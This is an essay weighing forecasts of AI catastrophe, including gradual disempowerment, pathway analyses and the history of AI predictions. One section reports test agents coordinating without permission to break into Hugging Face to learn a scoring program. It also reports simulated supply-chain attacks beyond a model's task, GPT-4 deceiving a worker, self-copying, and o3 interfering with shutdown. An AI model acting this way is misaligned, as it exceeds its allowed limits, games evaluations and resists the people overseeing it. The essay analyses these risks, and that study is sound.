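*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no AI ever plotted against them. It starts from the fact that economies, governments and cultures now serve human interests fairly well, partly because people deliberately steer them by voting or choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think these systems serve us mainly because they can't run without us, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

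One possible path to catastrophe runs through the economy. Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the United States, and workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. Companies sell people coffee because people have money, and most people have money because someone needs their work. If AI could do that work better and more cheaply, employers would have less reason to pay people, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. A firm that kept humans in charge would lose business to its rivals.

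The early stages might look encouraging. In one economic model that the paper adapts, wages rise while people are still needed for tasks that machines can't do, then collapse before automation is complete.

Governments also depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Rulers who needed educated workers and willing soldiers had good reason to open schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded mainly by AI companies to today's "rentier states", which get most of their money from oil or similar sources and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Even dictators have reason to be careful when human police and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but machines in those roles might not refuse.

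Culture has had a similar safeguard, because beliefs that ruin the people who hold them tend to die out with those people. If AIs produced and spread most ideas, a harmful belief could thrive without any healthy human believers.

The most original part of the argument is that a sensible attempt to use one of these systems to fix a problem in another could make a different problem worse. For example, a government could tax AI companies and give everyone an income. People would then depend on the government for their living while it no longer depended on them for its revenue, so they would have less power over it than before.

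People might be unable to afford food and energy because AIs had outbid them, or they might live comfortably but have no say in what happened next. Both outcomes would count as catastrophes if the loss of control was permanent.

### Does this route escape the missing-path objection?

This route requires AIs that can outperform people at nearly every job, including those of soldiers, judges and managers, but not nanotechnology, secret plans or a sudden leap in ability. Kulveit and colleagues mostly assume that such AIs will arrive. But assuming this is a smaller step than assuming a superintelligence that defeats all resistance, and AIs' recent progress in computer work gives it some support.

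The gap is now in how institutions would behave. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) has a flowchart of this route, in which AI takes people's jobs and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. Between those two stages, voters could demand an income from the state, workers could strike, and governments could ban machines from some jobs.

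Jedlička's main criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) is that Kulveit and colleagues describe only the feedback that makes things worse and treat people almost as onlookers. He accepts that technology changes society, but workers have resisted new technology before. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. The people whose jobs are now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. Jedlička also doubts that the same decline would happen everywhere, since the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions.

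Jedlička's examples show that resistance is likely, but not that it would succeed, so his own account has a missing step too. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the looms stayed in use. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance. They argue that firms and countries that hold out will fall behind the rest, and that states with AI police could stop protests before they grew. The success of resistance therefore depends a lot on people objecting while governments still need them.

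Other comparisons are more hopeful. Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work, and many receive more from the state than they pay in tax, yet politicians compete for their votes. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one with a large oil income since the 1970s, which suggests that good institutions can outlast some of the conditions that produced them. Neither case is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, though, because pensioners live among workers whom the state needs, and Norwegians still pay high taxes.

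Gradual disempowerment answers much of the objection about capabilities but replaces it with an objection about politics. Historians and economists have long studied strikes, oil states and automation, whereas I. J. Good's intelligence explosion has no precedents. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest measures such as AI's share of national income, how many major company decisions AIs make, and how complicated new laws have become. If AI spread widely and none of these changed much, we would have reason to doubt the forecast. The claim that the loss of human influence would be global and permanent needs much stronger evidence, because a country that went badly wrong would serve as a warning to others.

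### A list of what would have to go wrong

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026), Sienicki and Sienicki say they are examining several possible pathways rather than proposing one detailed account. They don't estimate a probability, and they deliberately leave out methods of causing harm.

They do show that a complete path to catastrophe would have to explain how technical alignment, testing, containment, government, emergency intervention and finally recovery would each fail in turn. They say each step needs its own argument, because evidence for one doesn't support the next. For instance, a disaster that wrecked the world economy might leave most people alive and able to rebuild.

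They also separate the chance of a disaster from the chance of surviving it:

P(existential outcome) = P(disaster) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without a disaster)

Q is the chance that, after a civilisation-scale disaster, humanity still avoids extinction, permanent collapse and permanent loss of control. If the chance of such a disaster is 20 per cent and Q is 95 per cent, the first term, which is the chance that a disaster happens and leads to one of those outcomes, is only 1 per cent. RAND's study helps estimate the chance of avoiding extinction, since it gives reasons to expect some survivors. Gradual disempowerment belongs in the last term, which someone who thinks only about attacks will leave out.

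The paper is therefore a guide to what forecasters should argue, and it doesn't work out a path to catastrophe itself. Some of this vagueness is justified, because publishing a complete plan for killing everyone would warn about AI but also give the plan to people who might use it. The lack of a published detailed plan is thus weak evidence that no plan would work. But critics needn't give forecasters credit for arguments that nobody can examine.

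### The break-in at Hugging Face

Critics could once say that nothing like the scenarios had ever happened, but this was weak evidence about which side was right. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, November 2025) argues that we should become more sceptical of a catastrophe in the near future because, in the sixty years since Good's article, nobody had seen sustained recursive self-improvement, an AI with strategic awareness of its own, or a lethal misalignment that engineers couldn't fix. Forecasters expect these only from very capable AI, and for most of those sixty years computers couldn't write a sensible paragraph, so both sides would have predicted that none of these things would happen in that time.

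Less than eight months later, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. Jerry Kaplan said in his interview with Mounk that the company first switched off the safety controls, which is reasonable in such a test. One program then started about a thousand agents and gave each a problem to work on. The agents weren't supposed to communicate with one another or reach the internet.

METR studied the agents' records and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August 2026. It counted about 1,200 agents, which had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR thought the attack was mainly meant to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

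The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that agents from its own test were probably responsible.

### Simulated attacks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour in a simulation, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or services they rely on. Nobody had asked for these attacks, and their targets were outside the limits of the task. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 per cent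 of runs.

The figures count completed attacks, so they depend on skill as well as on how often a model oversteps its task. The newer model isn't necessarily more than four times as likely to break the rules, because Sol might have started just as many attacks and failed at most of them. Everything also took place in a simulation, which can't show how real defenders would have responded.

### Two readings of the incidents

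The incidents show that some capabilities forecasters used to assume now exist. Karnofsky did not specify how his hypothetical AIs would coordinate, but in July 2026 hundreds of agents coordinated without permission and got into a real company's systems before their makers noticed.

Kaplan thinks this description comes from science fiction. He says that one program ran many times, rather than a horde of agents recruiting one another, and that the test environment had failed, so the program didn't "break out". He blames the test's designers for what he calls "incompetence and negligence". He compares removing the safety controls to cutting a car's brake line, after which a crash should surprise nobody. He says AI products can do a lot of damage, as can a toy that a child might choke on. But he sees extinction by AI as he sees an alien invasion, as something he can't rule out and doesn't worry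 about.

He is right that the agents, which were working on a test, showed no sign of wanting to harm humanity. But Bostrom's argument doesn't require hostility, and breaking into another company's computers because of a test score is a small example of the behaviour Bostrom predicted.

Kaplan's point about the single program is less reassuring than he suggests. Karnofsky's AIs are copies of one program too, and at Hugging Face more than half of the copies acted together, although about 500 did not. It is also little comfort that human error was the cause, because most of the scenarios begin with a company's mistake.

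Kaplan is more convincing when he says that the incident provides little evidence about extinction. The agents didn't control any physical system that could kill people, and they relied on OpenAI's computers and staff to keep running. They showed part of the third of RAND's four requirements, because they acted for days before anyone at OpenAI knew, but they showed nothing of the first or the fourth. The July attack is still good evidence about how an AI might get out of control.

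### What AI has and hasn't shown

The *International AI Safety Report* (February 2026) judged that current systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists what they would have to get much better at: planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut them down. The July attack, which came after the report, is relevant to several of these abilities, but it lasted only three days.

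Researchers have tested some of the other abilities:

- In 2023, testers had GPT-4 ask a freelance worker to solve one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. It claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker helped.
- In 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai told two fairly small models to copy themselves. One succeeded in half of the trials and the other in nine out of ten, but nobody was trying to stop them.
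- In 2025, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, told OpenAI's o3 to allow itself to be shut down in the middle of some mathematics problems. It interfered with the shutdown in 7 runs out of 100.

These tests show that an AI can sometimes do such things in favourable conditions. The scenarios require it to do them reliably, for a long time, against people trying to stop it. In the table, "not shown" means there is no public evidence that an AI can do something, which is different from evidence that it never will.

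| What the AI must do | Where it matters | Status | Evidence so far | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break into an organisation's computers | Sable; Karnofsky | Shown in the world | The attack on Hugging Face | Success against prepared opponents in many countries |
| Coordinate with other AIs without permission | Karnofsky; *AI 2027* | Shown in the world | About 700 agents in the same attack | Staying united for months |
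| Speed up AI research | *AI 2027* | Shown in the world | Anthropic's faster progress, for which AI deserves some credit | A 50-fold speed-up, with AI choosing the research |
| Deceive a person who can help with its task | *AGI Ruin*; Karnofsky | Shown only in tests | GPT-4 and the freelance worker | Getting help with something dangerous |
| Copy itself | Karnofsky; Sable | Shown only in tests | The Fudan trials | Finding and keeping computers that its makers don't control |
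| Resist being switched off | Nearly all takeover scenarios | Shown only in tests | o3's interference with shutdown | Success against people determined to switch it off |
| Hide a hostile plan for months or years | *AI 2027*; Karnofsky | Not shown | Brief deception in tests | Fooling suspicious experts for a long time |
| Win control of governments | *AI 2027* | Not shown | Officials already ask chatbots for advice | Persuading them to hand over power |
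| Design radically new physical technology with few experiments | *AGI Ruin* | Not shown | AI designs proteins, but people still test them; beginners in a laboratory trial gained little clear benefit from AI | Nanotechnology that works almost at once |
| Do nearly every job better and more cheaply than people | Gradual disempowerment | Not shown | Strong results in coding and mathematics | Most physical work, and tasks that need judgement |
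| Keep an economy running without people | Any scenario in which everyone dies | Not shown | Factories with many robots still rely on human staff and suppliers | Mines, power stations, chip factories and repairs |

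## Do past forecasts show that obstacles overturn predictions?

AI has not yet won control of a government or run an economy without people, so anyone who expects this soon is predicting how fast AI will gain the abilities it still lacks. People have made such predictions since the 1950s. Critics often cite the failures, in which researchers made a promising start, said the rest would take a few years, and then met an obstacle that delayed them for decades.

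### Simon's ten years

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, made four predictions at a conference about what computers would do within ten years. He had some reason for confidence, because he and his colleague Allen Newell had recently helped write the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics.

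| Simon's prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | A program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra from the 1930s, in 1996; whether it was important is debatable |
| A computer will write music that critics value | Some listeners admired computer compositions in the style of Bach in the 1990s; others did not |
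| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs | This hasn't happened |

Two forecasts from 1965 were wrong. Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. I. J. Good, in his article on the intelligence explosion, thought it more likely than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" before 2000.

What stopped the chess programs was the number of possibilities. A player typically has about 35 legal moves, so looking one move further ahead for each side multiplies the work by about 1,200 (35²). A program that Alex Bernstein wrote at IBM in 1957 avoided most of this by considering only seven moves at each turn. It looked two moves ahead for each side, which came to 2,800 positions, and it took eight minutes, or about six positions a second. Deep Blue examined about 200 million a second:

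200,000,000 ÷ 6 ≈ 33 million ≈ 2²⁵

That is 25 doublings in forty years, or one every 19 months. Programmers also found better ways to search, but Simon's main mistake about chess was to underestimate how much computing it would take. Engineers eventually supplied that computing, thirty years after his deadline.

### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought researchers like Simon were making a more basic mistake by assuming that an early success is on a continuous path to the goal, so that more of the same will get there. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), written for RAND, he remarked that by their standards the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon. He later called this mistake the first-step fallacy, a name he took from the philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel.

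Bar-Hillel had seen an obstacle overturn a prediction in machine translation. In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed journalists a computer translating more than 60 Russian sentences, using 250 words and six rules of grammar. One of the organisers thought that useful translation in important fields might be three to five years away. In 1960 Bar-Hillel illustrated the obstacle with a sentence from a story about a boy looking for his toy box: "The box was in the pen." A reader knows that this must be a playpen, because a toy box won't fit inside a writing pen. To choose the right word in another language, a computer would need to know the sizes of ordinary things and a great many similar facts. Bar-Hillel called the idea of giving a machine so much knowledge "utterly chimerical". In 1966 a government committee reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more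 expensive than human translators, and most American funding soon disappeared.

The obstacle Bar-Hillel identified was real and lasted for about half a century, but he was wrong to think nobody would ever overcome it. Language models now translate the sentence easily because they have learned from far more text than any encyclopaedia contains.

Something similar happened after the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI got its name. The organisers expected to describe features of human thought precisely enough to build them into a machine. In *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*, the writer Robert Wright explains to Mounk that nobody managed those descriptions and that they proved unnecessary. Engineers instead trained large networks without understanding how the brain works.

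Newport makes Dreyfus's argument about today's companies. He writes that we are "many, many key technical innovations away" from a superintelligence, if one is possible at all, and that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. A long run of progress doesn't refute him, because someone climbing a tree also makes steady progress until the top branch. He may well be right that more innovations are needed, but the companies have also changed how they train their models, notably by rewarding success at difficult tasks, and they now use AI to look for further improvements. History is little help in guessing how long the missing innovations will take, since even Bar-Hillel, who understood the problem he studied as well as anyone, couldn't foresee how it would be solved.

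### A million robotaxis

Self-driving cars are a more recent example, and a better one for the critics, because the forecasters had working machines and billions of dollars. In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered a prize for a driverless vehicle that could cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best entry got about seven miles. The next year five vehicles finished a similar course, and by the mid-2010s companies were promising dates for self-driving cars. John Zimmer, the president of Lyft, said in 2016 that autonomous cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. Elon Musk said in 2019 that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year.

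Neither prediction came close. In February 2026 Waymo, which began as Google's project, said it was giving more than 400,000 driverless rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Around then, Uber was handling roughly 40 million trips and deliveries a day, about 700 times Waymo's daily rate. Driverless taxis are an ordinary service in a few cities, but most of the world doesn't have them.

The early successes were misleading because a car has to drive well nearly all the time. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 how hard it would be just to show that it does. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles. To be 95 per cent confident that driverless cars were no worse, a company would need them to go this far without killing anyone:

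3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million ≈ 275 million miles

(The 3 is used because an event you expect three times has about a 5 per cent chance of never happening.) A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than twelve years.

Whether a dangerous AI would face the same obstacle depends on what it was doing. Many failures are acceptable in AI research, because a researcher can discard a bad experiment and try another. A secret plot against humanity is more like driving, since a single mistake in front of an alert person could end it. The history of self-driving cars is therefore a better reason to doubt the late stages of *AI 2027*, when the AI plots against humanity, than the early ones, when it does AI research.

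### Always about twenty years away

Individual failures could be bad luck, so Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 257 predictions about AI together in *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing To* (2012). Of the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI, more than a third put it 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. Experts' predictions were much like non-experts', and so were failed predictions compared with those that hadn't yet failed. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, and found no support for it.

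This should make us distrust forecasters who rely on expertise alone. Someone who could really see AI approaching would give shorter estimates as time passed, such as twenty years, then ten, then five. But the collected forecasts weren't a random sample, because someone who thinks AI is two centuries away has little reason to publish a date.

More recent surveys don't show a constant wait of twenty years. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2022, and again in 2023, when machines would outperform people at every task. The median answer dropped from 2060 to 2047, so in one year the expected wait fell from 38 years to 24. The researchers might have learned something from ChatGPT, which came out between the two surveys, or got caught up in the excitement. In 2023 they were also asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and the median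 answer was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two answers should be fairly close. The gap of 69 years suggests that many researchers had no settled view.

### Forecasts that came true too soon

Obstacles don't always overturn predictions, and some advances in AI have come earlier than expected. The economist David Friedman recalled in Cato Unbound that before AlphaGo became the world's strongest Go player, the consensus in the field was that a program was at least five to ten years from beating a human champion. He concluded that programming sometimes improves suddenly, so human-level AI could come "next week. Or next century. Or never."

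In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict how AI would do on several tests a year later. They expected the best model to score about 13 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, but it scored 50 per cent. They also underestimated progress on a broad test of academic knowledge, though they slightly overestimated it on recognising images altered to fool a computer.

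In the largest tournament, held in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. About half were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of forecasting politics and economics, and the rest were mostly specialists. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) reports that the superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance, and the specialists 8.6 per cent, that an AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI did so in July 2025.

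One miss is weak evidence, since events with a 2.3 per cent chance happen about once in 43 cases. But both groups also underestimated progress on the tournament's other AI benchmarks, and the superforecasters did worse than the specialists. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute judged from recent benchmark results that its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

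The superforecasters had also put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, while the specialists in AI put it at 3 per cent. The superforecasters' short-term errors don't show that they were wrong about this too, because the institute found that accuracy on the short-term questions had little connection with how worried people were about the long term. People who are good at predicting test scores may have no special insight into whether an AI would turn on us, or what we would do about it.

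Even people who work on AI risk have underestimated how much AI would speed up research. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ryan Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October was about 2 times, though not all of that came from AI.

### Pinker's record

Alexander accuses Pinker of wrongly doubting, at each stage since around the time of GPT-2 in 2019, that AI would get much cleverer than it already was. In 2022 Pinker guessed that bigger models would keep failing at problems like the sum about trophies. In 2023 he pointed out that AI couldn't work out that someone who was alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Later models solved both problems easily.

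The remark about exponential improvement is harder to judge. Time horizons have grown exponentially since then. The best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen faster since 2024 than before, but that doesn't necessarily mean they are growing exponentially.

According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, Pinker admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become, and that he didn't expect AI companies to release their products so recklessly. The second admission should trouble him more, because part of his case against catastrophe is that people will be sensible enough not to build or release a machine that threatens them. The unforeseen-obstacles argument also depends on surprises that make catastrophe less likely, and the companies' recklessness was not a surprise of that kind.

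This is a reason to give less weight to Pinker's intuitions about what the next few models won't be able to do. It doesn't show that he is wrong about extinction, since he could have misjudged language models and still be right about what a capable AI would want.

### Scenarios that readers can mark

In his open letter, Pinker asked Alexander whether bets shouldn't be about "verifiable predictions". Some of the forecasters have made many such predictions. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus approvingly quotes the commentator Casey Mock, who says the forecasters' predictions have been wrong "nearly without exception". That judgment is too harsh, at least for Kokotajlo.

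In August 2021, sixteen months before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about the future. He correctly predicted that companies would spend more than $100 million on training a single model, that the United States would restrict exports of AI chips, and that models would do better by reasoning at length before answering. Williams thinks the story has held up surprisingly well. It is weakest on society. Kokotajlo expected AI propaganda and censorship to have split the internet into separate political territories by 2026. People do worry about this, but most still use the same few websites.

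We should allow for luck. If a hundred people had written such stories in 2021, and each had a one-in-twenty chance of looking accurate by luck, about five of them would look accurate now, and we would hear mainly about those five. *AI 2027* is a fairer test of Kokotajlo's forecasting, because he was already known for the earlier story when he wrote *AI 2027*.

It started out too fast. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected AI agents to score 85 per cent by the middle of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in software, and the best models that summer got about 75. When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's first year, it found that progress on the things it could measure had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. It later said "more like 75%". If AI kept to either pace from April 2025, when the scenario came out, the main events would happen on these dates:

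| Event in *AI 2027* | Date in the story | At 75% of the pace | At 65% of the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI programs better than any human | March 2027 | Late 2027 | Early 2028 |
| An AI is better than any human at AI research | September 2027 | Mid-2028 | Late 2028 |
| AI kills almost everyone | Mid-2030 | Spring 2032 | Spring 2033 |

These are only illustrations, because a forecast of accelerating progress gives no reason to expect a constant delay. But they show that a forecast can be wrong about speed by a third and still offer little reassurance. Pinker noted with some amusement in November that 2027 was about six weeks away. He also noted that the forecasters' median dates were later than 2027, so an uneventful 2027 would count against their forecast less than its title suggests.

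METR's report on Anthropic has since changed some people's view of the schedule. thezvi reads it as "several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline". We can check this with the scenario's own formula, in which better algorithms account for half of progress. For progress as a whole to double, AI would have to multiply the speed of algorithmic research by 3:

½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2

METR's estimate for October 2026 puts Anthropic roughly on the schedule in *AI 2027*, if the scenario's multiplier rises smoothly through 2026. METR thinks only about 80 per cent of the acceleration came from AI, which makes AI's share of the speed-up 1.8 rather than 2. That corresponds to a multiplier of 2.6, which the scenario would reach in about October. If AI had caused all of the acceleration, the multiplier would be 3. *AI 2027* reaches that level in January 2027, so Anthropic would be about three months early.

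The match is rough because METR's range runs from 1.3 to 3. The low end would put Anthropic about eight months behind the story, and the high end about five months ahead.

Another weakness of the 65 and 75 per cent grades is that the forecasters marked their own work. In 2010 the inventor Ray Kurzweil reviewed 147 predictions he had made for 2009 and judged 86 per cent of them correct or essentially correct. When Armstrong asked volunteers to mark Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 from one of the same books, they rated only about four in ten true or mostly true.

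Even honest forecasters can grade their own predictions too generously. In 2022 Alexander bet a reader that within three years an AI would be able to draw five complicated scenes, such as a raven with a key in its beak in a stained-glass window. Three months later he announced that he had won, but withdrew the claim after readers looked at the pictures and disagreed. He eventually won with a model from 2025. He was right about where the technology was going, but he was not a reliable judge of when it had arrived. The AI Futures Project at least marked itself down, which makes its self-assessment more believable than a perfect score would have been.

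### What AI can do and what people do with it

Much of the disagreement about the forecasting record comes from mixing predictions of what AI will be able to do with predictions of how widely people will use it and what will change as a result.

During AI's first fifty years, most forecasts of what it would be able to do, including Simon's and Good's, were too early. Since about 2015, such forecasts have more often been too late, at least for tasks a computer can grade. Forecasts of AI's use and social effects have more often been too early throughout, especially when they came from people who build the technology.

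In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they did. AI has become very good at reading many kinds of scan. But American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025, because radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis. Hinton has since said that he was thinking only about image analysis and got the timing wrong.

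There are exceptions. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users in about two months, which hardly anyone had foreseen.

Mock's complaint is strongest on politics. He says the forecasters expect powerful people to respond sensibly to good arguments, and leave out bad faith, impulsiveness and petty rivalries. He cites a dispute in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, refused to let the American military use the company's AI for mass surveillance or for weapons with no human in control. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, turned to OpenAI instead. The example fairly shows how hard politics is to predict, but it isn't reassuring, because the unforeseen event removed a safeguard.

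Critics can find a better precedent outside AI. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. As Friedman points out in Cato Unbound, nearly every significant figure agreed that population growth was a looming catastrophe, but then extreme poverty fell and people in poor countries ate more. Farmers had planted new varieties of wheat and rice, and India's wheat harvest more than doubled between 1965 and 1972. This case closely fits the unforeseen-obstacles argument, because the danger was real and Ehrlich's confident forecast left out the gains in farming that countered it.

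But the new wheat had already transformed harvests in Mexico before Ehrlich's book came out, so a forecaster who had studied farming there would have had good reason to be more hopeful. A critic of AI forecasts would have a much stronger case if they could likewise point to a method of controlling AI that already worked on a smaller scale and only needed to spread.

The two kinds of error affect the catastrophe forecasts differently. Gradual disempowerment depends almost entirely on people and institutions adopting AI, so the record suggests it would take longer than the technology alone would allow. The early part of *AI 2027* takes place inside one company that is eager to use its own product, so the record gives much less reason to expect a delay there. The later part requires armies and governments to hand over control within a year or two, which is the kind of forecast that has most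 often been too early. Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, thinks their best arguments show at most that the forecasters are wrong about speed and scale, not about AI's direction.

### Which forecasts we remember

Writers on AI forecasts often quote Herbert Simon's failed predictions. The cautious predictions of his time are harder to find because they are less interesting to repeat. People also tend to forget wrong predictions that something was impossible once it exists. A list of famous failures therefore shows that confident AI forecasts sometimes fail, but it can't be used to estimate how often AI forecasts fail in general.

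Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy go further and say that using the past to dismiss the risk "stands on shaky ground". They are right if they mean that old failures don't prove the next forecast false. But they can't ignore the record entirely, because it also includes failed forecasts from their own side. Around the end of the 1990s, the young Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. He has since disowned much of what he wrote then, but the guess is still relevant to how much we should trust his predictions about timing.

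People sometimes prevent a disaster because they believed the forecast. Before the year 2000, experts warned that computers storing years as two digits would fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. But countries that had spent much less, such as Italy, also had few problems, so it is hard to say how much of the danger was real.

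Anyone checking past forecasts of human extinction would find that they had all failed, whether the danger had been tiny or large, because no one would have survived a correct one. The thousands of years of failed predictions that critics sometimes cite therefore can't show how large the danger was.

Survival is still some evidence against a forecast of extinction, even though nobody would be around to see such a forecast come true. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a man who faces a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The man would not be alive to wonder about it if they had hit him, but he should still suspect that they meant to miss. In the same way, someone who gave a 90 per cent chance of extinction by 2020 should have lost credibility when 2021 arrived, because survival was much less likely on that view than on a more hopeful one.

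The same reasoning helps very little with forecasts whose dates haven't come. A person who expects AI to kill everyone in 2035 and a person who thinks it never will both expected us to be alive in 2026. To choose between them now, we have to look at where their predictions for the years before 2035 differ, such as how fast AI research speeds up and whether AIs keep getting better at hiding what they do. If people lost control of AI but survived, that forecast would be easier to check afterwards, but by then they could no longer do anything about it.

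## Does ignorance of future obstacles make catastrophe less likely?

Some critics argue that nobody can know where AI is heading, because its future depends on discoveries nobody has made yet. They think this lets them reject a forecast of catastrophe without studying how earlier forecasts turned out. David Hume made a similar point in "Of Commerce" (1752), warning against acting on long chains of reasoning about consequences because "something is sure to happen" that will upset them. Two centuries later, Karl Popper tried to prove a stronger claim.

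### Popper and Deutsch

Popper was arguing against historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which we can work out where society is heading. Many Marxists believed this. His argument, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), has three main steps:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
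3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper's argument depends mostly on its second step, that we can't predict what we will come to know. If you could say today exactly what physicists will discover in 2040, you would already have discovered it. In a more formal version, Popper imagines a calculating machine set to predict its own future results. The machine has to do the calculation to find the answer, so the answer always comes too late to be a prediction. He thought the same must be true of a society trying to predict what it will know.

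Popper's argument rules out less than it seems to. He accepted that an economist can predict what will happen under stated conditions. We can also predict that something will improve without knowing how. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year. In 1975 he changed the rate to every two years, but the doubling went on for decades, through manufacturing methods he couldn't have described in 1965. Popper's argument is therefore stronger against a detailed story about the future than against a trend, although nothing guarantees that a trend will continue.

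The physicist David Deutsch, who admires Popper, makes a related distinction in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). A prediction is a conclusion about the future that follows from a good explanation, while a prophecy is a claim to know what nobody can know yet. Astronomers can predict an eclipse because no discovery we make before then will move the Moon. But Deutsch recalls a student of environmental science who told him in the 1970s that colour television couldn't last, because the screens needed europium, a rare metal, to produce red. The student was prophesying, because he assumed nobody would invent another kind of screen.

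*Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* describes how Deutsch's work changed the mind of someone who had believed for about a decade that AI was humanity's greatest threat.

Deutsch also thinks that prophecy tends to be too pessimistic, because we can often foresee a problem but leave out solutions that nobody has thought of yet. Paul Ehrlich's forecast of famine went wrong in much this way.

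AI is different because the danger, a superintelligence, would also have to come from future discoveries, so we are ignorant about both the problem and the solution. By Deutsch's standard, much of *AI 2027* is prophecy, but so is any confident claim that people will learn to control a superintelligence in time.

### Surprises in both directions

Popper's premise therefore counts against the critics who rely on it, because if we can't predict what people will discover, we can't predict that they will discover obstacles. Hume said only that events would turn out differently from what we expected, and they could turn out worse.

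In 2023 Alexander coined the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for reasoning from "we can't predict anything about this" to "it will be fine". He was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had called for "radical agnosticism" about the risk from AI. Cowen's argument was better than the fallacy, because he also thought nobody could foresee the results of holding AI back.

Nuclear physics shows how surprises can speed up a dangerous technology. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who expected to get power from atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Many physicists still believed that a bomb would need tonnes of uranium, until Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in 1940 that about a kilogram of uranium-235 might be enough. The real figure was tens of kilograms,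 but they were right that an aircraft could carry a bomb.

An invented example shows what surprises do to a probability. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if nothing unexpected happens. There is a 40 per cent chance of an obstacle that cuts the risk to 2 per cent, a 20 per cent chance of a shortcut that raises it to 25 per cent, and a 40 per cent chance of no surprise. The overall risk is then:

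0.4 × 2% + 0.2 × 25% + 0.4 × 10% = 9.8%

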